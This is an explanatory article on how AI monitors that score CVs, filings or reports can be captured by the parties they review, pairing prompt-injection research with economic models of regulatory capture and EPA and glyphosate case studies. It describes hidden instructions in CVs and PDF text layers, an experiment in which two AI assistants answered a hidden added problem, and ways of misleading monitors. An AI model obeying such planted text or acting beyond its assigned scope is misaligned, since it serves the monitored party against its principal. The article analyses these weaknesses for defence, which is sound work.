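# Capture of AI Monitors by the Documents and Parties They Monitor

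## What it means for an AI monitor to be captured

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads, checks or judges the documents or conduct of others on behalf of a person or institution. For example, a recruiter might give a language model a list of job requirements and have it score every CV. The recruiter is the principal, the person the monitor works for. Each applicant is a monitored party, who wrote the document under review and gains from a favourable verdict. AI monitors are one kind of AI delegate, a system that acts for somebody else. People now use AI monitors to read court filings, scientific manuscripts, adverts, software and company reports.

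Some monitored parties write text intended to influence the AI system that reads it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a hypothetical example involving a recruiter's AI system. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system does so. This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. It is indirect because the applicant has no access to the system except through the document. Search Engine Journal has reported on a real court filing that contained tiny white type telling any AI model to agree with the filing.

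Economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture to describe government regulators that come to serve those they supervise. An AI monitor is captured when its verdicts shift, lastingly or repeatedly, towards the monitored party's interest and away from the principal's. How far the comparison with regulators holds depends partly on how a language model processes text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

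A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV go into the same sequence. Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted text, and nothing in the architecture separates the two. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of prompt injection to this lack of separation.

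Engineers have met this problem before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who could whistle the right tones could control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how AT&T fixed this by sending control signals over a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting a user's input as a command.

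David C argues that language models allow no such repair. A programmer can enforce the distinction between commands and stored values in a database because the engine handles them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. Training and labelling can make injection harder, but on this view they may never eliminate it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its special privileges on that party's behalf. A captured official is in much the same position, because the principal grants the authority but somebody else directs its use.

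Developers label the parts of the sequence, marking some text as the user's request and other text as outside material that the model should read but never obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They trained simple classifiers to recover a passage's label from that activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could not learn from style. When they then applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed, text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even if it was labeled as outside material. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

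### The text layer

The document the monitor reads may also differ from the one its principal sees. A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page and, often, a text layer of machine-readable characters that software can extract separately. The text layer lets people search the document or have it read aloud, but it need not match the visible page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) treats hidden prompts as a mismatch of this sort, and notes that web pages allow it too, since comments in a page's source code are not displayed but can still reach a model.

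*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), which tested 16 software stacks for processing PDFs and seven commercial AI services, describes PDFs whose extracted text differs in meaning from the visible page even when they contain no hidden text. Users do not ordinarily see the extracted text, so a recruiter who opens a CV to check a model's score may be reading a different text from the one the model scored.

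A small experiment from November 2026 combined both weaknesses. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an Algebra II quiz and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. The quiz had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same on the page, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem, the equation t² − 11t + 24 = 0, along with requests for an AI solver to identify itself, for a cryptographic signature and for a line from *The Shining*.

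Both assistants solved only the printed problems on the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem correctly (t is 3 or 8), though both noticed something odd about it. Claude wrote that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it still did the extra algebra. Both resisted the more conspicuous additions. Neither supplied the signature or the film line, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity.

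Howard ran each assistant once per version, so the four answer sheets don't give a failure rate. The behavior also has an innocent reading, since the request was for a complete answer sheet and a teacher who read either sheet containing the hidden problem would have learned about it. Still, the teacher had set the scope of the work by handing over a page with five questions, and the hidden text expanded it. The assistants didn't follow the text that looked like commands, but they did answer the added problem, which looked like part of the job.

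A larger test by Dong and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, also found that a model can notice a problem and fail to resist it. In 47% of the 634 turns where a small model had encountered an injected instruction and a detector had flagged it, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A monitor's remark that a document looks suspicious is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is sound.

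### What economists mean by capture

The theory of regulatory capture usually starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he disputed the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people, which no firm can do, and an industry may seek to use that power to get subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer entry barriers over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it.

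Stigler's example was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average railway haul was long, which meant that trucks competed less with the railways. These three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks.

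Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers tied the idea to his name. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket praises the article but lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses, with the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. The trucking figures show why the claim is too strong, since they fit the railways' interests but also fit a legislature that worried about its roads and listened to its farmers.

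### How to tell whether a monitor is captured

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out to make the charge harder to bring. They define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging it should do three things:

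- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture too readily because scholars have let suggestive evidence stand in for these steps. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come round to the railways' view in time. The letter contains only a prediction by an observer with a stake in the outcome, yet writers have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Stigler inferred a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss answer with a point from the economist Roger Noll that every regulation shifts income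 towards someone, so a search for winners will always find them. They also object to the usual remedy, which is to abolish the regulation. In what they call weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it.

They acknowledge that their standard will miss some real capture because intent is hard to document. They consider it hard to prove that the industry caused the shift even at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not admitted a new trunk airline since 1938.

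AI monitors make parts of this standard easier to meet. The principal's interest is often written down in the task the monitor received. To look for a shift, a researcher can run the same model on the same document with and without the suspect passage, as many times as necessary, which is impossible with a federal agency. Intent is fairly plain when an applicant has hidden a command in a CV, but much less so when the applicant has only written a flattering one, which is normal. The standard also requires repetition, so a model that yields once to one applicant has only made a bad decision. The term "capture" starts to apply if the same trick works on every run, or if the verdicts lean the same way across many applicants.

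### Four routes to a monitor's verdict

Capture can happen without a bribe. Carpenter and Moss collect accounts of regulators swayed by threats of political or legal retaliation, by long contact with an industry's way of thinking, and by the industry's command of expertise and information. Informational capture works by controlling what the monitor learns, without bribes, jobs or threats.

This form of capture matters most for AI monitors. The usual worry about delegation is the principal–agent problem, in which the agent given a task has different motives from the principal and knows things the principal does not. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, though they add that models have shown something like one in controlled tests. A monitored party can hardly offer such a system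 a job, but it can supply most of what the system reads. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

A monitored party has roughly four ways to use its position. The first is to plant an instruction, as the applicant with the hidden line does. This works only if the monitor mistakes data for a command, and it leaves a trace in the file that an investigator can find.

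Selective or false evidence can also capture a monitor. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, distinguishes this from prompt injection using two airline adverts. The first gives a price of £100 and an instruction to ignore cheaper competitors. The second gives the same price and a promise of a 90% refund after three days. The second advert contains no instruction, but if the refund is a lie, it can cost the customer just as much. A filter that looks for commands will pass it, and a false claim need not look different from a true one. Developers cannot solve this by making the monitor immune to persuasion, because a monitor that no evidence can move is useless. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios in which a research agent had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. Without safeguards, the models, all from 2025 or earlier, included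 between 62% and 98% of the misleading documents.

A party also shapes the verdict when it writes most of the record or the first draft of the decision, even if each sentence is defensible. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described regulators swamped by more information than they could sift. An AI monitor that searches for its own sources is similarly exposed. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) proposes measuring this exposure by planting one, three or five misleading passages among the ten an agent retrieves. The score is the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong, so cases where it declines to judge are not counted.

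Finally, the monitored party can influence who the monitor is. Carpenter and Moss give the example of banks that choose their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator. A company that picks the model that will audit it, pays for the audit or writes the model's instructions has the same kind of advantage, even if it is honest in every document it submits.

Some of these routes to capture may work differently on AI monitors than on human ones. A human inspector who found invisible text ordering her to approve a permit would probably hold it against the applicant, while a model might obey it. A long filing can take up her working day, while a model can read it in minutes, although the model still gets most of its information from the party that wrote most of the text. False evidence and influence over the choice of monitor seem to work more similarly on people and models.

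## Economic models of a monitor who learns from the monitored

Economists usually model capture with three parties: a principal, a monitor, and a monitored party who knows more than the other two. Their models differ over the monitor's incentives and what the monitored party can do to the evidence. Both matter for AI monitors. A language model with no stake in the factory it inspects should be hard to capture if capture always requires a monitor with something to gain. But if an honest monitor can go wrong merely because the factory supplies its information, replacing a human inspector with a language model solves much less of the problem.

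### Paying the monitor to stay silent

In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of a hierarchy, a supervisor watches an agent on a principal's behalf and sometimes finds evidence against the agent, who can bribe the supervisor to hide it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) takes the same approach to regulation. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor, and the agent is a firm that knows its own costs. Because Congress doesn't know them, it has to pay enough for a high-cost firm to survive, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference, which economists call an information rent. The agency sometimes obtains proof that costs are low. It can give the proof to Congress, which then removes the rent, or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

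The principal can prevent the bargain by outbidding the firm. Write B for the firm's loss if the supervisor reports. Secret favours are an inefficient way to pay people, so suppose the firm must spend 1 + c dollars to give the supervisor a benefit worth one dollar. The most the supervisor can receive for silence is then B/(1 + c), and a reward R for reporting prevents collusion when

R > B/(1 + c).

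Suppose a factory will have to buy a $100,000 filter if an inspector reports its emissions. If the factory spends $1.25 for each dollar of benefit to the inspector, it can offer a benefit worth at most $80,000, and the environmental agency must pay more than that to get a report. If the agency pays only when the inspector finds something, and that happens in one inspection out of five, the rewards cost about $16,000 per inspection. An agency that values each report at only $50,000 would do better to offer no reward and accept that the inspector won't report.

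Lowering B may be cheaper than raising R. If the filter cost $40,000, a reward of just over $32,000 would be enough. The journal version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), concludes that the way to guard against capture in regulation generally is to reduce interest groups' stakes in it. It also predicts weak incentive schemes for regulated firms. A firm that keeps only a small share of any savings has a smaller rent to protect and so less to spend on buying silence, but it also has less reason to cut its costs.

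The model in *The politics of government decision-making* differs from a simple market for influence, which another summary of the paper describes as one where the group with the highest willingness to pay captures the regulator. In the model, the agency sells Congress's ignorance, so a group that profits from that ignorance has more power than one that would profit from an accurate report.

Rewards work here only because the inspector cannot invent evidence. Otherwise, the inspector might fabricate a violation to collect the reward, or threaten to do so unless the factory paid.

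Collusion can also begin before any evidence exists. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) let the agent pay the supervisor not to monitor at all. They find that the principal can ignore such deals when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. AI monitors are cheap to run, but one that reads only the factory's own file may be unlikely to produce much information.

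An AI monitor with no agenda has no use for money, so the agency doesn't have to offer it more than the factory does. That requirement still applies to the people around the monitor. Suppose a company sells monitoring software to the factories that the software will evaluate, much as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. A contract worth $100,000 a year gives the company an incentive of that size to make the software lenient.

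The model also does not cover planted instructions. A monitor that obeys hidden text in a filing suppresses evidence without being paid to, so the agency cannot prevent this by paying more for honest reports.

Repeated interaction strengthens the monitored party's position. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm and a principal who interact repeatedly, while the experts who collect the evidence change over time. An AI monitor that starts each review with no memory of earlier ones resembles those experts. A factory that submits a report every month can learn which wording passes, while the monitor reviews each report as if it were the first.

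### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose now that the inspector is honest and nobody can bribe her. The factory holds the evidence and chooses how much of it to show her, but it cannot lie. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls this kind of situation a persuasion game and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as an example.

In a simple example, a factory's emissions record deserves a grade from 1 to 4, where 4 is the best and each grade is equally likely. The factory has a certificate that proves its grade, and it wants the inspector's estimate to be as high as possible. If the inspector draws no conclusion from silence, she gives a silent factory the average grade, 2.5. Factories with a 3 or 4 then show their certificates and those with a 1 or 2 don't, so the true average among silent factories is only 1.5. Once the inspector realises this and lowers her estimate to 1.5, a factory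 with a 2 gains by showing its certificate. Only factories with a 1 still have no reason to show theirs, so the inspector now knows every factory's grade, including the grades of those that stay silent.

A sceptical inspector can skip the intermediate steps by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and it applies to vague statements as well as silence. If a salesman reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Similarly, the inspector should read "at least a 2" as a 2.

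In Milgrom's general proof, any factory can obtain its true grade by disclosing everything, so none will accept a lower one. A rational inspector's estimates must also be right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high, and all must be correct.

The argument requires that the inspector can verify statements and knows when a factory is holding something back. Suppose that half of all factories have never had a test and cannot prove that they haven't. Out of every eight factories, four have no certificate, and the other four hold certificates for a 4, a 3, a 2 and a 1. If the last two hide theirs, six factories are silent. The four untested ones average 2.5, so the silent group's average is (10 + 2 + 1)/6, or about 2.17. A factory with a 2 does better by staying silent, and the process stops there. The untested factories that deserve a 4 lose from this, because the inspector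 cannot tell them apart from the factories that are hiding bad results. Milgrom mentions uncertainty about how much evidence the informed party holds as a promising extension but does not work it out.

Limited attention causes a different problem. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only k of the seller's N pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) where the seller always reports the k most favourable. If an inspector had time for only ten of a factory's 365 daily readings, the factory would show her its ten cleanest days. She would assume that the other days were no better than the worst of the ten, so she wouldn't be fooled, but she would still learn much less than the readings contain. A language model could read all 365 if the factory provided them.

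An inspector who lacks this scepticism might get help from the factory's opponents. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need the competition. For a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and the decision maker then needs less knowledge and sophistication.

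An opposing party can help the inspector learn the truth. In the example with four grades, suppose again that every factory has a certificate, but now its neighbours hold a copy and want the estimate to be low. The factory will prove a 4 or a 3, and the neighbours will prove a 2 or a 1, so even an inspector who gives every silent factory 2.5 will learn every grade. This works because the neighbours have the same evidence as the factory. Neighbours who know only what the factory has told them would add very little.

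The disclosure model predicts that an AI monitor will have trouble when its instructions cover only what a document contains. A language model that grades an emissions report on its contents may have no way of knowing that the report should include 365 readings. The principal can tell it this and add a rule that a missing reading counts as a failed one. That rule would not deal with false claims, such as the invented refund in Schlichtkrull's airline advert, because the disclosure model assumes that the monitored party cannot lie.

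### A test that the monitored party designs

Distrusting a factory's silence does not protect an inspector if the factory decides what evidence will exist. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who investigates a defendant and a judge who decides whether to convict. The prosecutor chooses the witnesses and forensic tests but must report the full outcome. The prosecutor gains from this choice even though the judge is perfectly rational and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

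Their numbers carry over to an inspection. Out of 100 factories, 30 comply with a pollution limit and 70 do not. The inspector passes a factory if it is at least as likely to comply as not. With no test, each factory has a 30% chance of being compliant, so she passes none of them. With a perfect test she passes 30. Now let the factories design the test, before anyone knows how it will turn out. They choose one that gives a good result to every compliant factory and to three in seven of the others:

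- 30 compliant factories get a good result (30 × 1);
- 30 non-compliant factories get a good result (70 × 3/7);
- 40 non-compliant factories get a bad result (70 × 4/7).

A factory with a good result has a 30/60 chance of being compliant. Those are even odds, so the inspector passes it. She passes 60 factories out of 100, twice as many as comply, without any mistake in her reasoning.

The only constraint on the factories is that a rational inspector's beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it. Here they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The factories cannot change that average, but they can choose how her beliefs are spread around it. Lowering her belief about a factory from 30% to zero does them no harm, because she would fail it either way. The best test for the factories therefore lowers her belief to zero for 40 of them, which raises it just enough for the other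 60 to pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain in the same way more generally when the decision maker would otherwise decide against the sender and small changes in her beliefs would not alter the decision.

The test does not improve the inspector's overall accuracy. Without it, she fails all 100 factories and is right about 70. With it, she correctly fails 40 and correctly passes 30 of the other 60, so she is still right about 70. A perfect test would make her right about all 100. Whether this counts as capture depends on the comparison. Her verdicts are as accurate as they would be with no test, but much less accurate than they would be with a test that the agency designed for its own purposes.

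A stricter inspector passes fewer non-compliant factories. If she requires a probability of compliance of at least t, and t is above 30%, a share of 0.3/t of the factories can obtain passes. At a threshold of 75%, she passes 40 of 100 factories, 10 of them non-compliant. At 90%, she passes about 33, of which about 3 are non-compliant.

The model assumes that the factory cannot distort or conceal the test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is often realistic. For example, the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, major medical journals accept only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone, and a software company that offers a free trial lets customers see the result directly. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcomes are the same if the factory can withhold a result, as long as the inspector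 knows which test it chose and can verify whatever it reports. She can then treat a missing result as a bad one.

No other way of communicating would give the sender a larger gain, so a rational inspector with these beliefs and this threshold would pass at most 60 of the 100 factories. If an AI monitor with the same starting information and the same rule passed 80, a slanted test alone could not explain it. The monitor would have to be making some error, such as obeying hidden text or believing a false claim.

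Up to that ceiling, a more intelligent monitor does not help, because the inspector in the example already reasons perfectly. Immunity to prompt injection does not help either. The inspector needs evidence that the factories do not control. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge the importance of this control when they discuss an unexpected witness, whose testimony the prosecutor would have to report even if it hurt the case.

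### Arguments the monitor cannot follow

Unlike the monitor in the persuasion example, real regulators do not understand everything they read. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, offer this as one explanation for the poor performance of bank regulation in the financial crisis. In their model, banks search for arguments against tighter regulation. Weak banks, which the regulator would like to regulate more strictly, have more trouble finding such arguments. But arguments differ in complexity, and a sophisticated bank can more easily produce one that the regulator does not understand.

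Suppose a bank submits 300 pages of mathematics to show that it needs no extra capital. A regulator who can follow the mathematics and finds it sound will approve it. A regulator who gets lost on page 20 has found no fault that would justify rejecting it, and to ask for help she would have to admit that she is lost. If she approves it, she looks just like the regulator who understood it. Hakenes and Schnabel conclude that regulators rubber-stamp weak banks because concern for their reputations keeps them from admitting ignorance.

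In this account, nobody pays the regulator. Her self-interest is limited to wanting to look competent, and approval is the easiest way to do so. The bank's best strategy is to be hard to understand, which it can do without saying anything false.

A language model has no career concerns, but commercial pressure on its developer might have a similar effect. Customers may prefer a monitor that always returns a score to one that often replies that it cannot assess a document. If developers train or instruct monitors to give a definite verdict, the monitors might behave like the regulator without having any motive to do so. A researcher could test this conjecture by adding difficult but irrelevant technical material to weak submissions, then repeating the test with a monitor that is free to abstain. If the economic model applies to AI monitors, the added material should raise the approval rate,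 and the freedom to abstain should lower it again.

Better AI monitors will understand more arguments, but monitored parties can also use AI to write more complicated ones, so the gap in sophistication may not close.

### Passing on the cheaper report

Many theories of capture rely on bribes, threats or career concerns. In *A Theory of Soft Capture*, Gautier and Agrell considered empirical support scarce for both bribery and "revolving doors", where officials go on to work for the industry they regulated. They instead proposed a model in which the firm and the regulator have compatible goals.

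In Agrell and Gautier's (2017) model, a political principal asks a regulator for information about a firm. Only the firm knows the truth. The regulator can produce an imperfect signal, such as a study of the firm's costs, but this is expensive. The firm offers a less accurate signal for free. The regulator passes on the firm's signal to save the expense, and the firm keeps a larger information rent because the principal learns less.

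An inspector who is paid for correct verdicts will forward the factory's study if her own would cost more than it adds to her expected bonus. Suppose her own study would cost her $5,000 and be right 90% of the time, while the factory's free study is right 70% of the time. If the agency pays her a bonus V for a correct verdict, her own study raises her expected bonus by 0.2 × V, so she will pay for it only if V is more than $25,000. With a bonus of $10,000, the extra accuracy is worth $2,000 to her, so she forwards the factory's study.

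The arrangement enforces itself because both sides already prefer it, so neither has promised anything or needs to punish the other for backing out. In Tirole's model, as Agrell and Gautier (2010) point out, any signal the supervisor reports reduces the firm's rent, so the firm pays for silence. But under soft capture, the firm is happy for the regulator to report, as long as she reports what the firm gave her. Agrell connects the idea to the widespread industry practice of commissioning consultants, experts and lobbyists to produce information for regulators.

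This may be the economic model of human regulators that best describes AI monitors. Summarising a factory's report takes a language model little computing. Checking the report against meter readings or satellite images requires access to other data, more computing and often a person's time. A principal whose budget covers reading but not checking has made the inspector's choice for the monitor. Under this model, an AI monitor's verdicts should follow the submission more closely as independent checks become more expensive. A larger budget should help only if the monitor spends it on outside evidence rather than on reading the same file for longer.

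### Which models need a self-interested monitor

Collusion requires that the monitor, or somebody who controls it, value what the monitored party can offer. Disclosure and persuasion require no such motive, and the inspector who passes 60 factories wants only to be right. The other two models fall in between. The regulator in them has a motive, but in an AI monitor a developer's instructions or a principal's budget could take its place.

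| Model | What the human monitor wants | What the monitored party supplies | Could it affect an AI monitor with no interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion (Laffont and Tirole) | Money, favours or a job | A payment for silence | Only through the people who build or run it |
| Disclosure (Milgrom) | An accurate estimate | A selection of true evidence | Yes, if it does not know what is missing |
| Persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | A correct verdict | The design of the test | Yes, even if it reasons perfectly |
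| Sophistication (Hakenes and Schnabel) | A reputation for competence | Arguments that are hard to follow | Yes, if its design discourages it from abstaining |
| Soft capture (Agrell and Gautier) | Lower costs | A free but less accurate report | Yes, if its budget does not cover independent checks |

A principal who suspects collusion can look for payments, contracts and job offers. The other four kinds of capture might leave no such evidence, because the monitored party has only supplied information. To detect them, the principal would have to compare the monitor's verdicts with evidence that the monitored party did not provide.

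## Three regulators who worked from the regulated party's information

Human regulators often get most of their information from the companies they regulate. A company can send more material than others can check, write text that the regulator adopts as its own, or leave out a fact that the regulator needs. American rules on toxic air pollution, the European Union's review of the weedkiller glyphosate and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX each show one of these mechanisms. The evidence of capture is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

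### Volume and the American air-toxics rules

Federal agencies in the United States must publish most proposed rules, invite comments from anyone and consider every comment they receive. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that because of this openness, a party can dominate a decision by sending so much information, or information that takes so much work to understand, that others cannot keep up. She calls this information capture.

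Appeal courts restrict the length of briefs, and sometimes their margins and font size, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time. Agencies have no similar limits on what companies submit. A company bears none of the agency's burden of reading its submission, and it has a legal reason to submit too much, because a party that doesn't raise an objection during the comment period generally can't raise it in court later. Wagner calls this absence of limits "filter failure", a phrase she takes from the writer Clay Shirky.

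The volume of material strains the agency's staff and everyone else who might take part. An environmental group with two scientists can't study thousands of technical pages for every rule, and it will struggle to raise money for an issue it can't explain to donors. As the material grows, such groups drop out. The agency then loses the people who would have told it which of the company's claims were wrong or trivial, and the only credible threat of a lawsuit comes from the industry. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between opposed parties can help a decision maker who lacks expertise, but if Wagner is right, the volume of material can remove that competition.

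Wagner's theory applies even to officials who are determined to resist capture. A firm that sends its regulator everything it knows in good faith could still capture it.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limits the toxic chemicals that one kind of plant, such as a boat factory or a coke oven, may release into the air. Congress required the limits for existing plants to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12% of them. Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting bribes, gifts and revolving doors, so any bias towards industry in its rules would more likely come from the process than from the staff.

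Law students used the EPA's log for each rule to record who had contacted the agency, when and how. They also read the EPA's descriptions of the most significant comments and its responses, and coded each resulting change as weakening or strengthening the rule.

| Measure | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
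| Share of all formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The imbalance was greatest before the EPA had published anything. Industry had about 120 informal contacts for every one by a public-interest group. (The article gives a ratio of at least 170, which does not match its own averages.) State regulators, who often but not always argued for stricter rules, averaged nine contacts. The EPA does not have to log contacts at this stage, so the counts are probably incomplete, though former staff told the researchers that the agency had not favoured either side in what it logged.

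The EPA requested much of this contact. It started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry, and its formal requests for information produced another 86 exchanges per rule. In an earlier study quoted by Wagner and colleagues, one official said the agency sought companies' help early because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

Commenters then raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made 13 changes in response. 83% of the changes weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. That is close to industry's 81% share of the comments, so an agency that gave every comment equal weight might have produced a similar result. The EPA favored weakening rules slightly more than that, rejecting about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one.

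The same thing could happen to an AI monitor. Even if it reads everything and judges each point on its merits, it may lean towards whoever raises the most points, especially if nobody has submitted the opposing ones.

The evidence about changes is weaker than the evidence about contacts. The students' coding was unreliable in places. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, it scored only 0.36 for changes that favoured public-interest groups. Wagner and colleagues could not separate large changes from small ones, and they assumed that weakening changes came from industry because the EPA generally did not name the companies behind a comment. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments, with a correlation of 0.56, but also with the number of comments from public-interest groups. Wagner and colleagues say this is because both sides comment more on the same rules.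 The pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that complicated rules attract more comments and need more corrections.

Alternatively, the EPA may have proposed stricter rules than it wanted and let industry bargain them down. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because courts review each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry. They could not test the possibility directly without the EPA's earliest drafts.

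Public-interest groups were nearly absent from the start, so the study does not show that volume drove them away, either. Publicity seems to have increased their participation. The 12 rules that major newspapers covered averaged almost ten comments from these groups, compared with 1.35 for the other rules, although most of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed. The groups put more of their effort into securing deadlines. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, which Wagner and colleagues attribute mainly to lawsuits by these groups. The deadlines may have backfired, since they leave an agency less time to gather its own information.

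The Clean Air Act supplies the specific public interest that the Carpenter and Moss standard requires, and there is some evidence of a shift away from it. Environmental groups won their challenges to five of the six rules that Wagner and colleagues counted as litigated to judgment, and in some of these cases the judges strongly criticised the EPA for protecting the public too little. But groups choose which cases to bring, and Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules, so we can infer little about the rest from the EPA's losses.

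The largest gap is that nobody has shown that the industry's messages caused the EPA's errors. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the imbalance meaningfully affected the final rules. The study therefore shows heavy dependence and makes capture plausible, but doesn't prove it. Wagner's theory also doesn't fit the standard well, because she thinks information capture can happen without anyone intending it.

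### Drafting and the glyphosate assessment

Some companies gave the EPA more than information. An official at one company described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with a preamble and technical data, and sending it to the agency before the agency had really started work. The official said the draft had "a tremendous impact", but no one has measured how much of it survived. Researchers have made that kind of measurement for a European decision on glyphosate.

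To renew a pesticide's approval in the European Union, a manufacturer must submit a dossier containing its own safety studies, summaries of them and a review of the published scientific literature. One member state writes an assessment report, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the other member states review. A group of companies called the Glyphosate Task Force applied to renew glyphosate's approval, and Monsanto scientists had written its literature review. Germany wrote the assessment report, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) handled the part on human health.

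In March 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) declared that glyphosate was not carcinogenic. The same month, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. The contradiction led critics to ask who had really written the German assessment. The German agriculture ministry replied that the chapters on the scientific literature contained only assessments by BfR staff.

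Nine members of the European Parliament commissioned *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019). Weber and Burtscher-Schaden used a text-matching program, WCopyfind, to compare the BfR's 1,004 pages on toxicology with the corresponding parts of the applicants' dossier. They then read the matching passages to see whether the BfR had made clear where the text came from, and classed a passage as plagiarism if the BfR had presented the applicants' words as its own.

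In the chapters on the companies' own studies, 81.4% of the text matched the dossier. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden did not count this as plagiarism, because the BfR had announced that it would reproduce the companies' summaries and had put its own comments underneath in italics. In the chapters on published studies, 72.8% of the text matched, and they classed 50.1% of the text as plagiarism.

The BfR had copied judgements as well as descriptions. Toxicologists often grade the reliability of a study on the Klimisch scale, which a scientist at the chemical company BASF developed with colleagues. The BfR's report contained 58 Klimisch evaluations of published studies, all with the same grades and remarks as the applicants' versions. As a result, according to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, the BfR did not class a single published study as relevant or reliable. The BfR also took most of its explanation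 of how it had reviewed the literature from Monsanto's account of its own review.

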